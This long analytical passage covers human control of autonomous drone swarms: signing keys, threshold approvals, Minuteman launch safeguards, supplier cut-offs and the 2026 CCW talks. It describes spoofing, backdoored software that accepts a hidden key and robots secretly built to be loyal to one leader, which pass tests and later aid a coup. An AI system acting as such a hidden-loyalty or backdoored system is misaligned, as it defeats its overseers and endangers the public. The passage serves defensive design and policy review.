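It also doesn't help when the enemy deceives the drone without sending an order. In 2012, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin, with official permission, diverted a small helicopter drone using false satellite navigation signals. Iran claimed to have captured an American stealth drone by similar means in 2011, but US officials blamed a malfunction. Military navigation signals that receivers can authenticate make such deception harder, but cheap drones often use civilian ones. In a swarm, giving one drone a false position can also make another crash, as happened in the simulations by Yao and colleagues.

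Cameras have the same weakness. Wilson and Donnelly, in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, describe patterns placed on a vehicle that make software mistake it for something else. They also imagine an attacker who alters the confidence limits in a swarm's targeting software, so that the drones attack civilian infrastructure. The operator's orders would still be genuine, and every drone would verify them correctly.

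A valid tag on a message from one drone to another proves at most which drone sent it, and that drone may have a broken camera or be in enemy hands. *A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety*, from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, recommends that drones authenticate every contact, assume that some threats come from inside the swarm, and discount reports from any drone the others find unreliable. This could limit the spread of a false target, but TII offers no measurements. An enemy who learned the discounting rule might try to make healthy drones look faulty so that the others ignore them.

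Anyone who steals a signing key can forge orders that the drones can't distinguish from the operator's. Special hardware can sign orders without revealing the key, which makes the key harder to copy. Someone who takes over the ground station can still use that hardware to sign orders, so security also depends on who holds the signing keys and whether one person can use them alone.

A dishonest or compromised supplier could do even more damage by delivering software that secretly accepts a second key. A drone running this software would pass testing because it would reject every forgery the testers tried. To find the flaw, engineers would have to inspect the source code, build the program themselves and compare the result with what is on the drones. They would also need some assurance that the chips can be trusted, since few armies make their own.

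### What a reviewer should ask to see

The reviewer should start with a list of every radio command the drones accept, including those for maintenance, testing and software updates. A signed stop order protects little if anyone can replace the software that checks the signature. For each command, the list should give the key that authorises it, how long the command remains valid and what the drone does if the check fails.

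Trials cannot confirm odds as small as one in 280 trillion. The evidence has to come from years of failed attempts by independent experts to break the published formula, and from a review of the code that uses it. Trials are better at exposing mistakes in how the swarm uses the formula. Testers should replay the orders from an earlier mission, deliver a genuine order ten minutes late, and restart a drone in mid-flight to check whether it still has the highest number it accepted stored.

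An independent team should also receive a drone that has flown and crashed, with enough time and equipment to extract what it can. Testers can then use whatever the team finds against the rest of the swarm on a closed range. The army should expect the team to break into that one drone, but the other 39 should still ignore forged orders.

The reviewer needs equally good evidence that the drones accept genuine orders. The 2025 range standard allows a receiver to miss or misread no more than one message in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing that a receiver meets that limit takes 30,000 messages without an error, or ten minutes of testing at 20 milliseconds per message. Testers should repeat the test with a weak and partly jammed signal, because a drone that rejects one genuine stop order in five isn't under reliable control, even if it also rejects every forgery.

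Finally, the army should show the reviewer when it created each key, which machines hold it and when it will destroy it. The reviewer can then simulate the theft of the signing key and time how long the army takes to replace it on every drone in storage.

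## Keeping the operator's own side from misusing the override

Even if an army keeps its signing keys safe from the enemy, someone on its own side has to hold them. Anyone who holds a key can send a wrongful order, and the drones will obey it because its signature is valid. In the invented example, people on the operator's side could misuse their power over the swarm in at least five ways.

| Who | What they do | Effect |
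|---|---|---|
| A commander | Extends the search area to a village where some of his soldiers died the day before | Lifts a limit |
| A national leader | Sends the swarm to a protest in the capital | Redirects the swarm and lifts its limits |
| An insider in the enemy's pay | Sends a stop order while the swarm is holding off an assault | Halts a lawful defence |
| The unit that flies the drones | Changes a setting so that one officer's approval is enough, because the second officer is slow to answer | Disables a lock |
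| A supplier | Switches off the satellite service that carries the operator's orders | Blocks every order, including a stop |

Better authentication would prevent none of this. The commander, the leader and the insider send genuine orders, the unit already has access to the drones' settings, and the supplier can cut the link without sending the drones anything. Cancelling the key, the usual remedy after a theft, may not be possible either, because a leader may be the only person with the authority to cancel their own key.

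### Soldiers who refuse

Until now, people who wanted to use an army against its own country have needed soldiers to cooperate. In August 1991 hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but members of the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. If machines do the work of soldiers and officials and obey one leader, that leader needs far fewer supporters to seize power. They also describe military robots that their makers have secretly built to be loyal to a particular person. Such robots could pass security tests and take part in a coup years later.

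Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, raised a similar concern in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to The Decoder, his main worry about autonomous weapons is that there may be too few "fingers on the button". SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his description of "millions or billions of fully automated armed drones" controlled by powerful AI.

Replacing many pilots with one operator removes a check on misuse, even if the average number of attacks stays the same. Suppose that 40 pilots each fly one drone, and that each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing to attack a crowd. On average, eight refuse and 32 attack. If one operator with the same chance of refusing directs all 40 drones, there is a 20 per cent chance of no attacks and an 80 per cent chance of 40, so the average is still 32. But with 40 pilots, at least one will almost certainly refuse, and that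 pilot may persuade others or warn the people below. A leader who expects this may never give the order. If the drones need only one operator, the leader can look for someone who will obey.

Soldiers' refusals have never been a reliable protection, though. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators, and the army went in without him. Soldiers also stage coups themselves. Machines that obeyed only an elected government might protect it from rebellious generals, so whether such machines make a coup more likely depends on who controls them.

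A swarm still needs people to arm and launch it, and they can refuse. But they may not know what the mission is for, since anyone who can redirect the swarm can wait until after take-off to give it the real target.

The objection about scale is stronger. Forty warheads could kill many people in a square, but they couldn't hold a capital, and no army has a force like the one Amodei imagines. The coup argument is mostly about future armies that have replaced most of their soldiers. The Decoder also reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition. That accusation is a reason to check Amodei's claims, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

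An army could restore part of the check by requiring several people to agree to the most dangerous orders, as the US nuclear forces have done for decades.

### The code of eight zeros

In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Bellovin (2004) explains in *The secret code is 00000000* that this kind of lock, called a permissive action link, sits inside the weapon behind a tamper-resistant barrier. The weapon won't work until someone enters the code. The locks kept weapons held by allies under American control, made captured weapons useless to an invading army, and prevented a desperate junior officer from using one without permission. But Bellovin says they were not meant to restrain America's own missile launch officers. The Pentagon was very worried that a faulty lock or procedure might prevent it from using its weapons when needed.

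Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the Air Force had defeated another safeguard because of a similar worry. Crews needed a code to enable the Minuteman, a nuclear missile in an underground silo, before launching it. Blair said that the code was eight zeros and that all the crews knew it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the military's reply to Congress that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman.

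Blair (2015) responded with extracts from the Air Force's own documents. A manual in force in 1973 says the eight code wheels will stand at 00000000 under normal conditions, and according to Blair its launch checklist has no step for entering any other code. The 1978 version has such a step. In 1977 the Air Force had installed new panels that needed a code from higher command. An official history of that year says this meant removing the enabling code from the crews' control centres.

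Blair chose these extracts himself, but they are hard to reconcile with the denial. The disagreement may be partly about wording, because a lock always set to zeros can be described as either a lock with a known code or no lock. If the extracts are accurate, crews before 1977 did not need a secret code from outside to enable their missiles.

Bellovin thinks Blair's original claim confused the lock inside the weapon with the controls on the missile that carries it. The distinction matters for a swarm too, because if only the ground station checks whether enough officers have approved an order, a military unit can get around the rule by using a different ground station. Each drone has to check the approvals itself, preferably in the separate module that controls its warhead.

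According to Blair, the Air Force introduced real codes in 1977 to save money on staff. It wanted fewer crews working longer hours, so it decided to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift. He says crews had been sleeping on duty all along, despite a rule that two people must watch each other. A rule that several officers must approve an order could be broken in the same way if busy officers lend each other their keys or keep them all in one drawer. Inspectors should therefore take drones from a unit's own store without warning and send them an order that is one approval short. They should also ask each officer to produce his own key.

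### Votes to launch

A single Minuteman crew can't launch a missile. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, two officers had to turn their keys in unison, and the switches were 12 feet apart so that one person couldn't reach both. This counted as one vote, and a launch needed a second from another control centre or an airborne command post.

One crew can also try to inhibit a launch, but several other crews together can override that crew, according to Wiese in the Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*.

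The control panel made inhibiting a launch much easier than voting for one. *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description* (Cannon, 2018) describes a control centre of about 1968. In peacetime the launch key stayed in a container that opened only with both officers' combinations. The switch that inhibited a launch was on the same panel as the launch switch, and crews normally left the plastic cover open so they could reach it instantly. Cannon, who is retired from the Air Force, says this was a safety requirement.

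These votes protect against a rogue crew but not against a wrongful order from the president, who alone can authorise a launch. The crews check that the order is authentic, and other parts of the system make it hard for crews to block the order. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* reports that if crews stop responding, the missiles can take a valid launch code from an aircraft, although they don't launch by themselves. The Air Force also screens its crews, which Wiese says removes people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when ordered.

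An army that copies the Minuteman launch votes gets good protection against misuse by junior officers but almost no protection against misuse by the person at the top. A nuclear deterrent needs crews who will obey, because an enemy who expected them to refuse might not be deterred. A leader who wanted to turn a swarm on his own population would also want obedient crews.

### How many people should agree

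Threshold authorisation extends the idea of a launch vote. An order is valid only if at least k of n keyholders approve it. Each keyholder reads the order on a separate screen and signs it with a separate key, and the drones count the valid signatures.

Engineers can also split one key into pieces. If two people must agree, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each keyholder knows one other point on the line. Any two of those points fix the line and reveal the key, but one point alone is consistent with every possible key. If three people must agree, a parabola replaces the line. Splitting the key keeps messages short, but the computer that joins the pieces holds the whole key for a moment, and the order carries no record of who approved it.

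Suppose the invented army has five keyholders. Each can be reached 90 per cent of the time and has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. If an order needs three approvals, the chance that enough keyholders can be reached is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 99.1%

The terms cover the cases where exactly three, four and five people answer. The same sum with 5 per cent in place of 90 gives the chance that at least three keyholders are corrupt:

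10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.12%

The table's last column drops the assumption of independence and includes an assumed 1 per cent chance that one cause, such as a powerful commander, corrupts all five keyholders together. Each keyholder's total chance of being corrupt is still 5 per cent.

| Approvals needed | Available | Open to abuse, if keyholders are independent | Open to abuse, with a shared cause |
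|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 22.6% | 19.4% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% | 1.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.00003% | 1.0% |

"Open to abuse" means that there are enough corrupt keyholders to send an order, though they would still have to find one another and want the same thing.

If keyholders are independent, requiring two approvals instead of one makes abuse ten times less likely and barely reduces availability. Requiring three is still a good trade-off. Requiring all five is a poor one for most purposes, since the army could not send the order on four missions out of ten.

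The last column is more realistic for officers under one command. The same superior may appoint all five, decide their promotions and order them to approve. They read the same intelligence reports, so a false one can mislead them all. If the army screens them for obedience, as the Air Force does with its missile crews, it removes the people most likely to disagree. When a shared cause can corrupt everyone, requiring more than three approvals hardly reduces the danger, but each additional one still makes the override less available.

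Keyholders can become unavailable together too. If all five work in one headquarters that loses its communications on 1 per cent of missions, even the rule that needs one approval is available on only 99 per cent of missions. Corrupt keyholders can also withhold approval from a proper order. If they always do, the availability of the rule that needs three approvals falls from 99.1 to 97.6 per cent.

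### Separate keys for separate powers

Each of an override's three powers can require a different number of keyholders. In the invented example, any one keyholder could stop the swarm, two could redirect it within its limits, and three would have to agree to lift a limit. Each power also needs its own keys, so that nobody can use a stop key to direct an attack.

A leader who can't find three people to lift a limit in flight can easily get around this arrangement by landing the swarm and relaunching it with different limits. Setting the limits before launch must therefore take as many approvals as lifting them in flight. Loose limits would leave another gap. If the search area includes both a battlefield and a town, two keyholders can send the swarm from one to the other without lifting any limit.

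Making it easy to stop the swarm also makes sabotage easier. If five officers hold stop keys, there is a 22.6 per cent chance that at least one is corrupt. If the army gives keys to 50 officers so that someone is always in a position to object, the chance rises to 92 per cent.

The drones can't distinguish a saboteur from an honest officer who has just seen buses of evacuees arrive, because both send the same valid order. Any rule that limits a saboteur's use of the override therefore limits the officer's too.

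| After one keyholder sends a stop | What a lone saboteur can do | What a lone honest officer can do |
|---|---|---|
| It lasts for the rest of the mission | Disable the swarm completely | Prevent all further misuse |
| Three others can cancel it | Delay the swarm until three agree | Prevent misuse unless three others support it |
| It lapses after two minutes unless a second keyholder confirms it | Prevent two or three attacks at the average pace | Gain two minutes to find an ally |

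The last rule works only if each keyholder can use this short stop only once per mission, because otherwise a saboteur could keep repeating it. The Minuteman missile system resembles the middle row of the table, since several crews can override a single crew that inhibits a launch.

Sabotage is less dangerous than it looks if the swarm's permission expires, because the enemy can already stop such a swarm by jamming it. On a road with 480 civilian vehicles, a lasting stop is therefore worth the risk. When a swarm is protecting soldiers from an assault and few civilians are nearby, the two-minute stop is easier to justify.

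### When a supplier can switch it off

An army may list every keyholder and still overlook a company that can stop the swarm. Reuters (2025) reported that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the satellite internet service Starlink, ordered an engineer in late September 2022 to cut coverage over parts of Ukraine, including Kherson, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. Three unnamed people familiar with the order said staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection and long-range artillery struggled to hit targets. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result, although Ukraine later retook the town.

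SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not say which parts were wrong. A few months earlier Musk had written of cutting off Starlink in Ukraine, "We would never do such a thing." Two named people who were in southern Ukraine at the time also described losing the connection, one for several hours and the other for several days. The claim that Musk ordered the outage depends on the three unnamed people, so the evidence for the order is weaker than the evidence for the outage.

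A more famous story about Starlink and Crimea concerns a different event. Musk's biographer wrote that Musk had switched off coverage there to prevent a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Musk said there had never been any coverage and that he had refused a request to provide it. The biographer later conceded that his account was flawed.

A supplier who cut the link to a swarm, even with good intentions, would have the same effect as an enemy who jammed it. The people who described Musk's order believed he feared Russian nuclear retaliation. Radosław Sikorski, Poland's foreign minister, told Reuters that in wartime "you want duplicated systems". For a swarm, that means a second link, from a different company, that can carry a stop order by itself.

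Software suppliers can also build restrictions into a product, and Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over this power in 2026. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* traces the dispute to negotiations over Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk.

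Replacing a supplier takes time. In March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited a Washington Post report that the military was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, even though the administration had said it would move away from Claude.

The courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon's fears were justified. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national security systems, and that officials had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage them. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation in a separate case under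 a different rule. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block work the Pentagon considered authorised, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Both courts could be right on the technical question, because a company may be unable to reach a model it has already delivered but still able to restrict the next version. An assessor should therefore ask a supplier about both kinds of control. Neither ruling, as reported, relied on a case in which Anthropic had sabotaged a system.

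Some people will see a supplier's restriction as a safeguard against a leader's abuse of the swarm, while others will fear that it could make the swarm fail in a lawful defence, and can object that nobody elected the supplier. An army can reduce the risk of such a failure without settling this argument, by requiring the supplier to disclose every restriction before delivery and refusing to install any update until the army's own testers and keyholders have approved it.

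### Keyholders outside the army

Giving keys to people outside the chain of command reduces the influence of a shared superior. Suppose three of the five keyholders are officers and the other two are a judge and a member of parliament. Lifting a limit takes three approvals, including at least one from the judge or the member of parliament. If the shared cause can corrupt only the officers, the chance that the order is open to abuse falls from 1.1 per cent to about 0.17 per cent. Availability falls only from 99.1 to 98.4 per cent.

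That assumes the outsiders answer as reliably as the officers. If each outsider can be reached only half the time, availability drops to 74 per cent. The army could pay them to be on call during missions, but they would still have to judge a military situation within minutes, largely from information the officers give them. A leader may also be able to replace the judge. An allied country would be harder to replace, but it has its own interests and might refuse an order the swarm's owner urgently needs. The Starlink case shows how much an outsider can affect a battle, even without a formal key.

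These drawbacks matter less for lifting limits than for the other powers, because an army can usually plan for a larger search area before launch. Outsiders should have no part in approving a stop, though they could hold their own stop keys.

### Records that are hard to falsify

A log of every order, with the names of those who approved it, would help a court to hold a commander responsible, and it would deter a saboteur who expected to stay in the army. The log is useful only if nobody can quietly rewrite it. One way to protect it is to give each entry a short digital fingerprint that also depends on the fingerprint before it:

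Hᵢ = F(entryᵢ, Hᵢ₋₁)

F is a published formula for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same result. Changing entry 12 changes its fingerprint and every later one, so anyone who has kept a copy of the latest fingerprint can detect the change.

An officer who controls the only copy of the log can change an entry and recalculate the fingerprints that follow. The ground station should therefore send each new fingerprint to someone outside the unit. The drones could also require a signed receipt from that person before lifting a limit, so that nobody can leave the order out of the log. A stop order should not have to wait for a receipt.

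Even a perfect log comes too late to protect the people the swarm has already attacked. It also won't deter a leader who expects to control the courts afterwards.

### Software that refuses

Software could take over part of the role of the soldier who refuses an order. Anthropic already builds Claude to decline some tasks. For a swarm, the simplest restriction is a list of places, such as the country's own parliament, that the drones will never attack, whatever their orders.

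A broader rule is harder to write. If drones were blocked from attacking anywhere inside their own country, a leader couldn't use them against demonstrators in the capital, but the army couldn't use them against invading troops there either. Ukraine has fought most of its war on its own territory. Software that judged each order individually would have to determine whether the people in a square were soldiers or demonstrators, relying on camera data that can be misread or on a commander who may be lying. An enemy who learned the rule could also exploit it by parking rocket launchers beside the parliament.

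*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments and developers set rules against AI systems assisting with coups. But anyone who can replace the software can delete such a rule. If an army requires three approvals to lift a limit but lets one technician install new software, that technician alone holds the more dangerous power. Updates therefore need at least as many approvals as lifting a limit, and the drones themselves have to check for those approvals.

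## Judging the swarm against law and policy

Keys and approvals determine who can direct a swarm, but whether anyone may launch it depends mostly on international humanitarian law, the rules for armed conflict. Many of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Russia, Ukraine, China and Britain have joined the protocol, while the United States, Israel and Türkiye have not. Customary law, which binds every state, contains the same basic duties, but states disagree about the details.

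### What a commander owes civilians

Distinction means that an army may attack only enemy fighters and military objectives. If there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, such as a house or a school, the army must presume that it is civilian. The protocol sets no numerical threshold for doubt, so a lawyer can't say exactly how accurate the swarm's software has to be. But if the drones in the invented example look only once at each vehicle, a third of their targets are civilian, which would be hard to defend under any interpretation of the rule.

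A vehicle's status can also change during a mission. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) separates objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, from objects that are military only because of how someone is using them. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is back in ordinary use by the time of the strike. The ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. Under that rule, the invented swarm could attack tanks but not civilian lorries that the enemy had borrowed.

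The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the commander expects it to cause incidental civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. On a narrow reading, incidental harm covers a passer-by near a tank but not the people in a misidentified bus, because the bus was the target. If the invented swarm looks at each vehicle only once, it harms about 15 people in wrongly targeted vehicles and about three in other ways. A lawyer who followed the narrow reading would count only the three and might approve the mission.

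The duty to take precautions closes much of this gap. Under Article 57 of the protocol, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify their targets and must choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm. If the drones can require two matching classifications out of three and still find nearly every military vehicle, an army that leaves this check switched off has not done everything feasible.

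### Whether the duty to cancel requires a link

Article 57 also requires an army to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. How this duty applies to a swarm that nobody can reach is disputed.

One reading is that the duty applies only while someone can act on it. Artillery isn't unlawful just because gunners can't recall a shell. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the duty extends only to people with the authority and "practical possibility" to cancel. On this reading, compliance depends on the commander's judgment before launch, and the army breaks no rule if jamming later cuts the link.

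On the opposing reading, choosing a swarm that can't be stopped may itself be a failure to take feasible precautions if the army could have sent one that can. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, which an army can hardly take with a weapon that accepts no orders after take-off. And armies could escape the duty to cancel an attack by removing the swarm's radio if that duty applied only to those able to cancel.

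The comparison with a shell becomes weaker the longer the drones stay in the air. Suppose buses of evacuees enter the invented search area at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that one arrives is 0.17 per cent during a shell's one-minute flight and 4.9 per cent during a 30-minute drone mission. The gunner has also chosen where the shell will land, while the swarm's operator doesn't know which vehicles the drones will attack.

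The article's wording supports either reading, and no court appears to have ruled on a swarm. An expiring permission makes the dispute less important, because a 60-second permission leaves the drones beyond human control for about as long as a shell is in flight. Without an expiring permission, an army must be able to justify at launch every attack that its limits allow over the whole half-hour.

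It is also unclear to whom a mistake must become apparent. One drone's camera may show children at the windows of a bus while the operator is looking at another drone's pictures. The duty falls on people, and nobody has seen the children. Designers should therefore make the drone suspend its attack when its sensors pick up signs of civilians, whether or not the law already requires this.

### One attack or forty

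The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". That leaves open whether 40 drones striking over half an hour carry out one attack or 40.

If the mission is one attack, the commander weighs the total expected harm against the total advantage once, before launch. Britain and several other NATO states have declared that they judge military advantage from an attack considered as a whole. Assessing the whole mission suits the way commanders plan, and it includes harm that would be missed if each strike were assessed separately, such as an ambulance trapped between two blocked roads. But the mission can be proportionate on average even when strikes near its end, with few military vehicles left, would be disproportionate on their own. Distinction still applies to every target, so an unlawful strike remains unlawful even if the other 15 are lawful.

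If each strike is a separate attack, somebody has to verify each target and weigh the harm from each strike, but after launch there may be nobody who can do this.

An assessor can apply both readings. The army can show that the mission as a whole is proportionate, and also that the last strike the mission's limits allow would be lawful by itself. The protocol already forbids one abuse of the broader reading, which is to bombard several clearly separate military targets in a town as if they were a single target. A swarm that picks out individual vehicles isn't bombarding in that sense, but its planners would make a similar mistake if they treated everything inside the search area as one objective.

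### Reviewing the weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States carries out similar reviews as a matter of policy.

Reviewers first have to decide what counts as the weapon. A single drone might pass review, and so might a group of three, but 40 together could behave in ways that neither review covered. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the Geneva talks, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" and other components. That wording is broad enough to cover all 40 drones as one system, and reviewers should assess them that way.

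Software updates can make a legal review out of date within weeks, and the experts in Geneva could not agree on what to do about this. At a September 2026 meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France listed legal reviews of modified systems among the subjects missing from the experts' agreement. The United States said states need more time to settle when and how to review modifications.

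According to the record of the negotiations in the 1970s, Article 36 requires a state to examine a weapon's normal or expected use but not to foresee all possible misuses. A swarm could therefore pass review even if one officer can lift all its limits. States don't have to publish their reviews, so outsiders usually can't find out what the reviewers asked.

### Who answers for an attack nobody intended

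Under the protocol, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may owe compensation if they break the rules. A victim's government does not have to prove that any individual meant harm, but it does have to show a violation, and a reasonable mistake may not count as one.

Convicting a person is harder because war crimes before the International Criminal Court normally require intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause a result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have interpreted the second option to require virtual certainty, so recklessness isn't enough.

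The argument for holding a commander liable is that the number of errors can be predictable even when nobody knows which vehicles they will affect. If the software classifies each of the 480 civilian vehicles once, the chance that it misidentifies none is 0.98⁴⁸⁰, or about one in 16,000. A commander who had read the test results would be virtually certain that the swarm would attack civilian vehicles. If two of three drones must agree, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false identification is 43 per cent, which is a serious risk but far from a certainty. Even if the commander was virtually certain of errors, a court would have to decide whether knowing that mistakes will happen is the same as directing an attack at civilians.

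The argument against convicting anyone for the attack on the bus is that nobody chose it as a target. The programmer never saw the road, the operator trusted the display, and the commander believed the targets were military. An honest mistake about the facts can rule out intent. The doctrine of command responsibility, which punishes commanders who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, also fits poorly because a drone can't commit a crime. An army may benefit from its commanders' ignorance, since a commander who never asked for test results is harder to convict than one who read them.

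Some courts have accepted a lower standard of fault. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, and national military law can punish negligence. A lower standard doesn't guarantee a conviction, and American investigators found no negligence in the 2003 Tornado shootdown.

Much of this dispute is about what the commander knew. An army can settle that in advance by having the commander sign an estimate of the number of wrong attacks before launch. A commander who signed an estimate of ten could not later claim that ten wrong attacks were unforeseeable.

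### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 contains some of the most detailed national rules. The January 2023 version appears to be still in force, but a replacement is overdue. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending, and no new version seems to have been published since. Anyone relying on the provisions below should first check whether the directive has been updated.

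The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Associated Press, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). The word "appropriate" can permit a weapon that picks its own targets without a person approving each one. A weapon like the invented swarm would need senior officials' approval before development and again before deployment, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive this if there is an urgent military need.

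The directive is chiefly meant to prevent unintended engagements. In the 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the term covers damage to people or objects that the operators did not intend to target, as well as "unacceptable levels of collateral damage". A drone that hits the right lorry has therefore still made an unintended engagement if it kills far more bystanders than the commander had accepted. The directive lists jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure, so designers have to plan for them.

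The 2023 directive is less specific about lost communications. It does not require a weapon to stop just because its link has failed, so a swarm that keeps operating under jamming can comply as long as it stays within the time and area its commanders intended.

The directive requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch a system's functions on and off. It also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Neither provision sets a maximum time for a stop order to take effect, so an army could meet both with a stop button that works on a test range without jamming but fails when jammed.

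The Pentagon's plans for future weapons give people a smaller role. According to NDTV, the targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official responded to the report by saying that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but that statement describes present practice, not the future systems in the doctrine.

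### What the experts agreed in September 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. During the night of 4 September 2026, a group of governmental experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument (Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026), but these elements are not binding.

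They define an autonomous weapon by what it can do, not by what its designers intended. A weapon still meets the definition if a commander has told it to attack a certain class of target. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the text distinguishes such a class from a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked themselves. The invented swarm hunts for any military vehicle in its area, so it counts as an autonomous weapon.

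The draft was fairly strong on human control. Three days before the agreement, a statement to the talks, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), listed what the paragraph on this subject then contained:

- a responsible chain of command that could assess whether the weapon's use was lawful
- limits on the type of target, time, area, scale and number of engagements
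- an assurance that only a human could change the targets and mission parameters
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

The agreed version is weaker. When in den Bosch presented it the following week, he said it required human judgment and control and specified how people exercise them, but he didn't mention deactivation. France listed limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters among the missing elements. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human control, and Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. The draft's deactivation clause therefore doesn't prove that states agreed to one. The final report is the authoritative text, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

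The chair had already made some of the cuts on 3 September. In a transcript of that day's session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explains that he deleted one disputed paragraph because some delegations rejected the word "shall" for sounding like a treaty, and "should" might have weakened existing duties.

States also interpret the remaining words differently. Italy said that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly". Türkiye stated for the record that control doesn't mean constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. On that interpretation, a swarm that flies within preset limits and never contacts its operator could still be under human control.

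### The outcome in November

The CCW's review conference had to decide what to do with these elements. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to this. Instead, the experts received a mandate to work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will recommend its legal form in 2028, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews, so a binding treaty is still possible but not guaranteed.

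Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

In August the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, and at the conference it counted more than 95 in favour of a treaty. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. This support has little effect in a forum where one objection can block a decision. The General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote, but the states that build the most advanced weapons might not take part.

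The ICRC wants binding rules that ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Anews reports that the ICRC saw the outcome as a missed opportunity.

The United States reportedly opposed a binding instrument. In September it had praised the experts' text and asked for several more years of detailed work on how existing law applies, with states voluntarily sharing their own practices. The strongest argument for this approach is that rules written without the main military powers may change little on the battlefield. However, the approach also lets those powers field weapons while the talks continue.

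Russia reportedly opposed binding rules too. It told the September meeting that existing law fully applies and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. Under that approach, no other state could object to a Russian drone without an antenna, like the one that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

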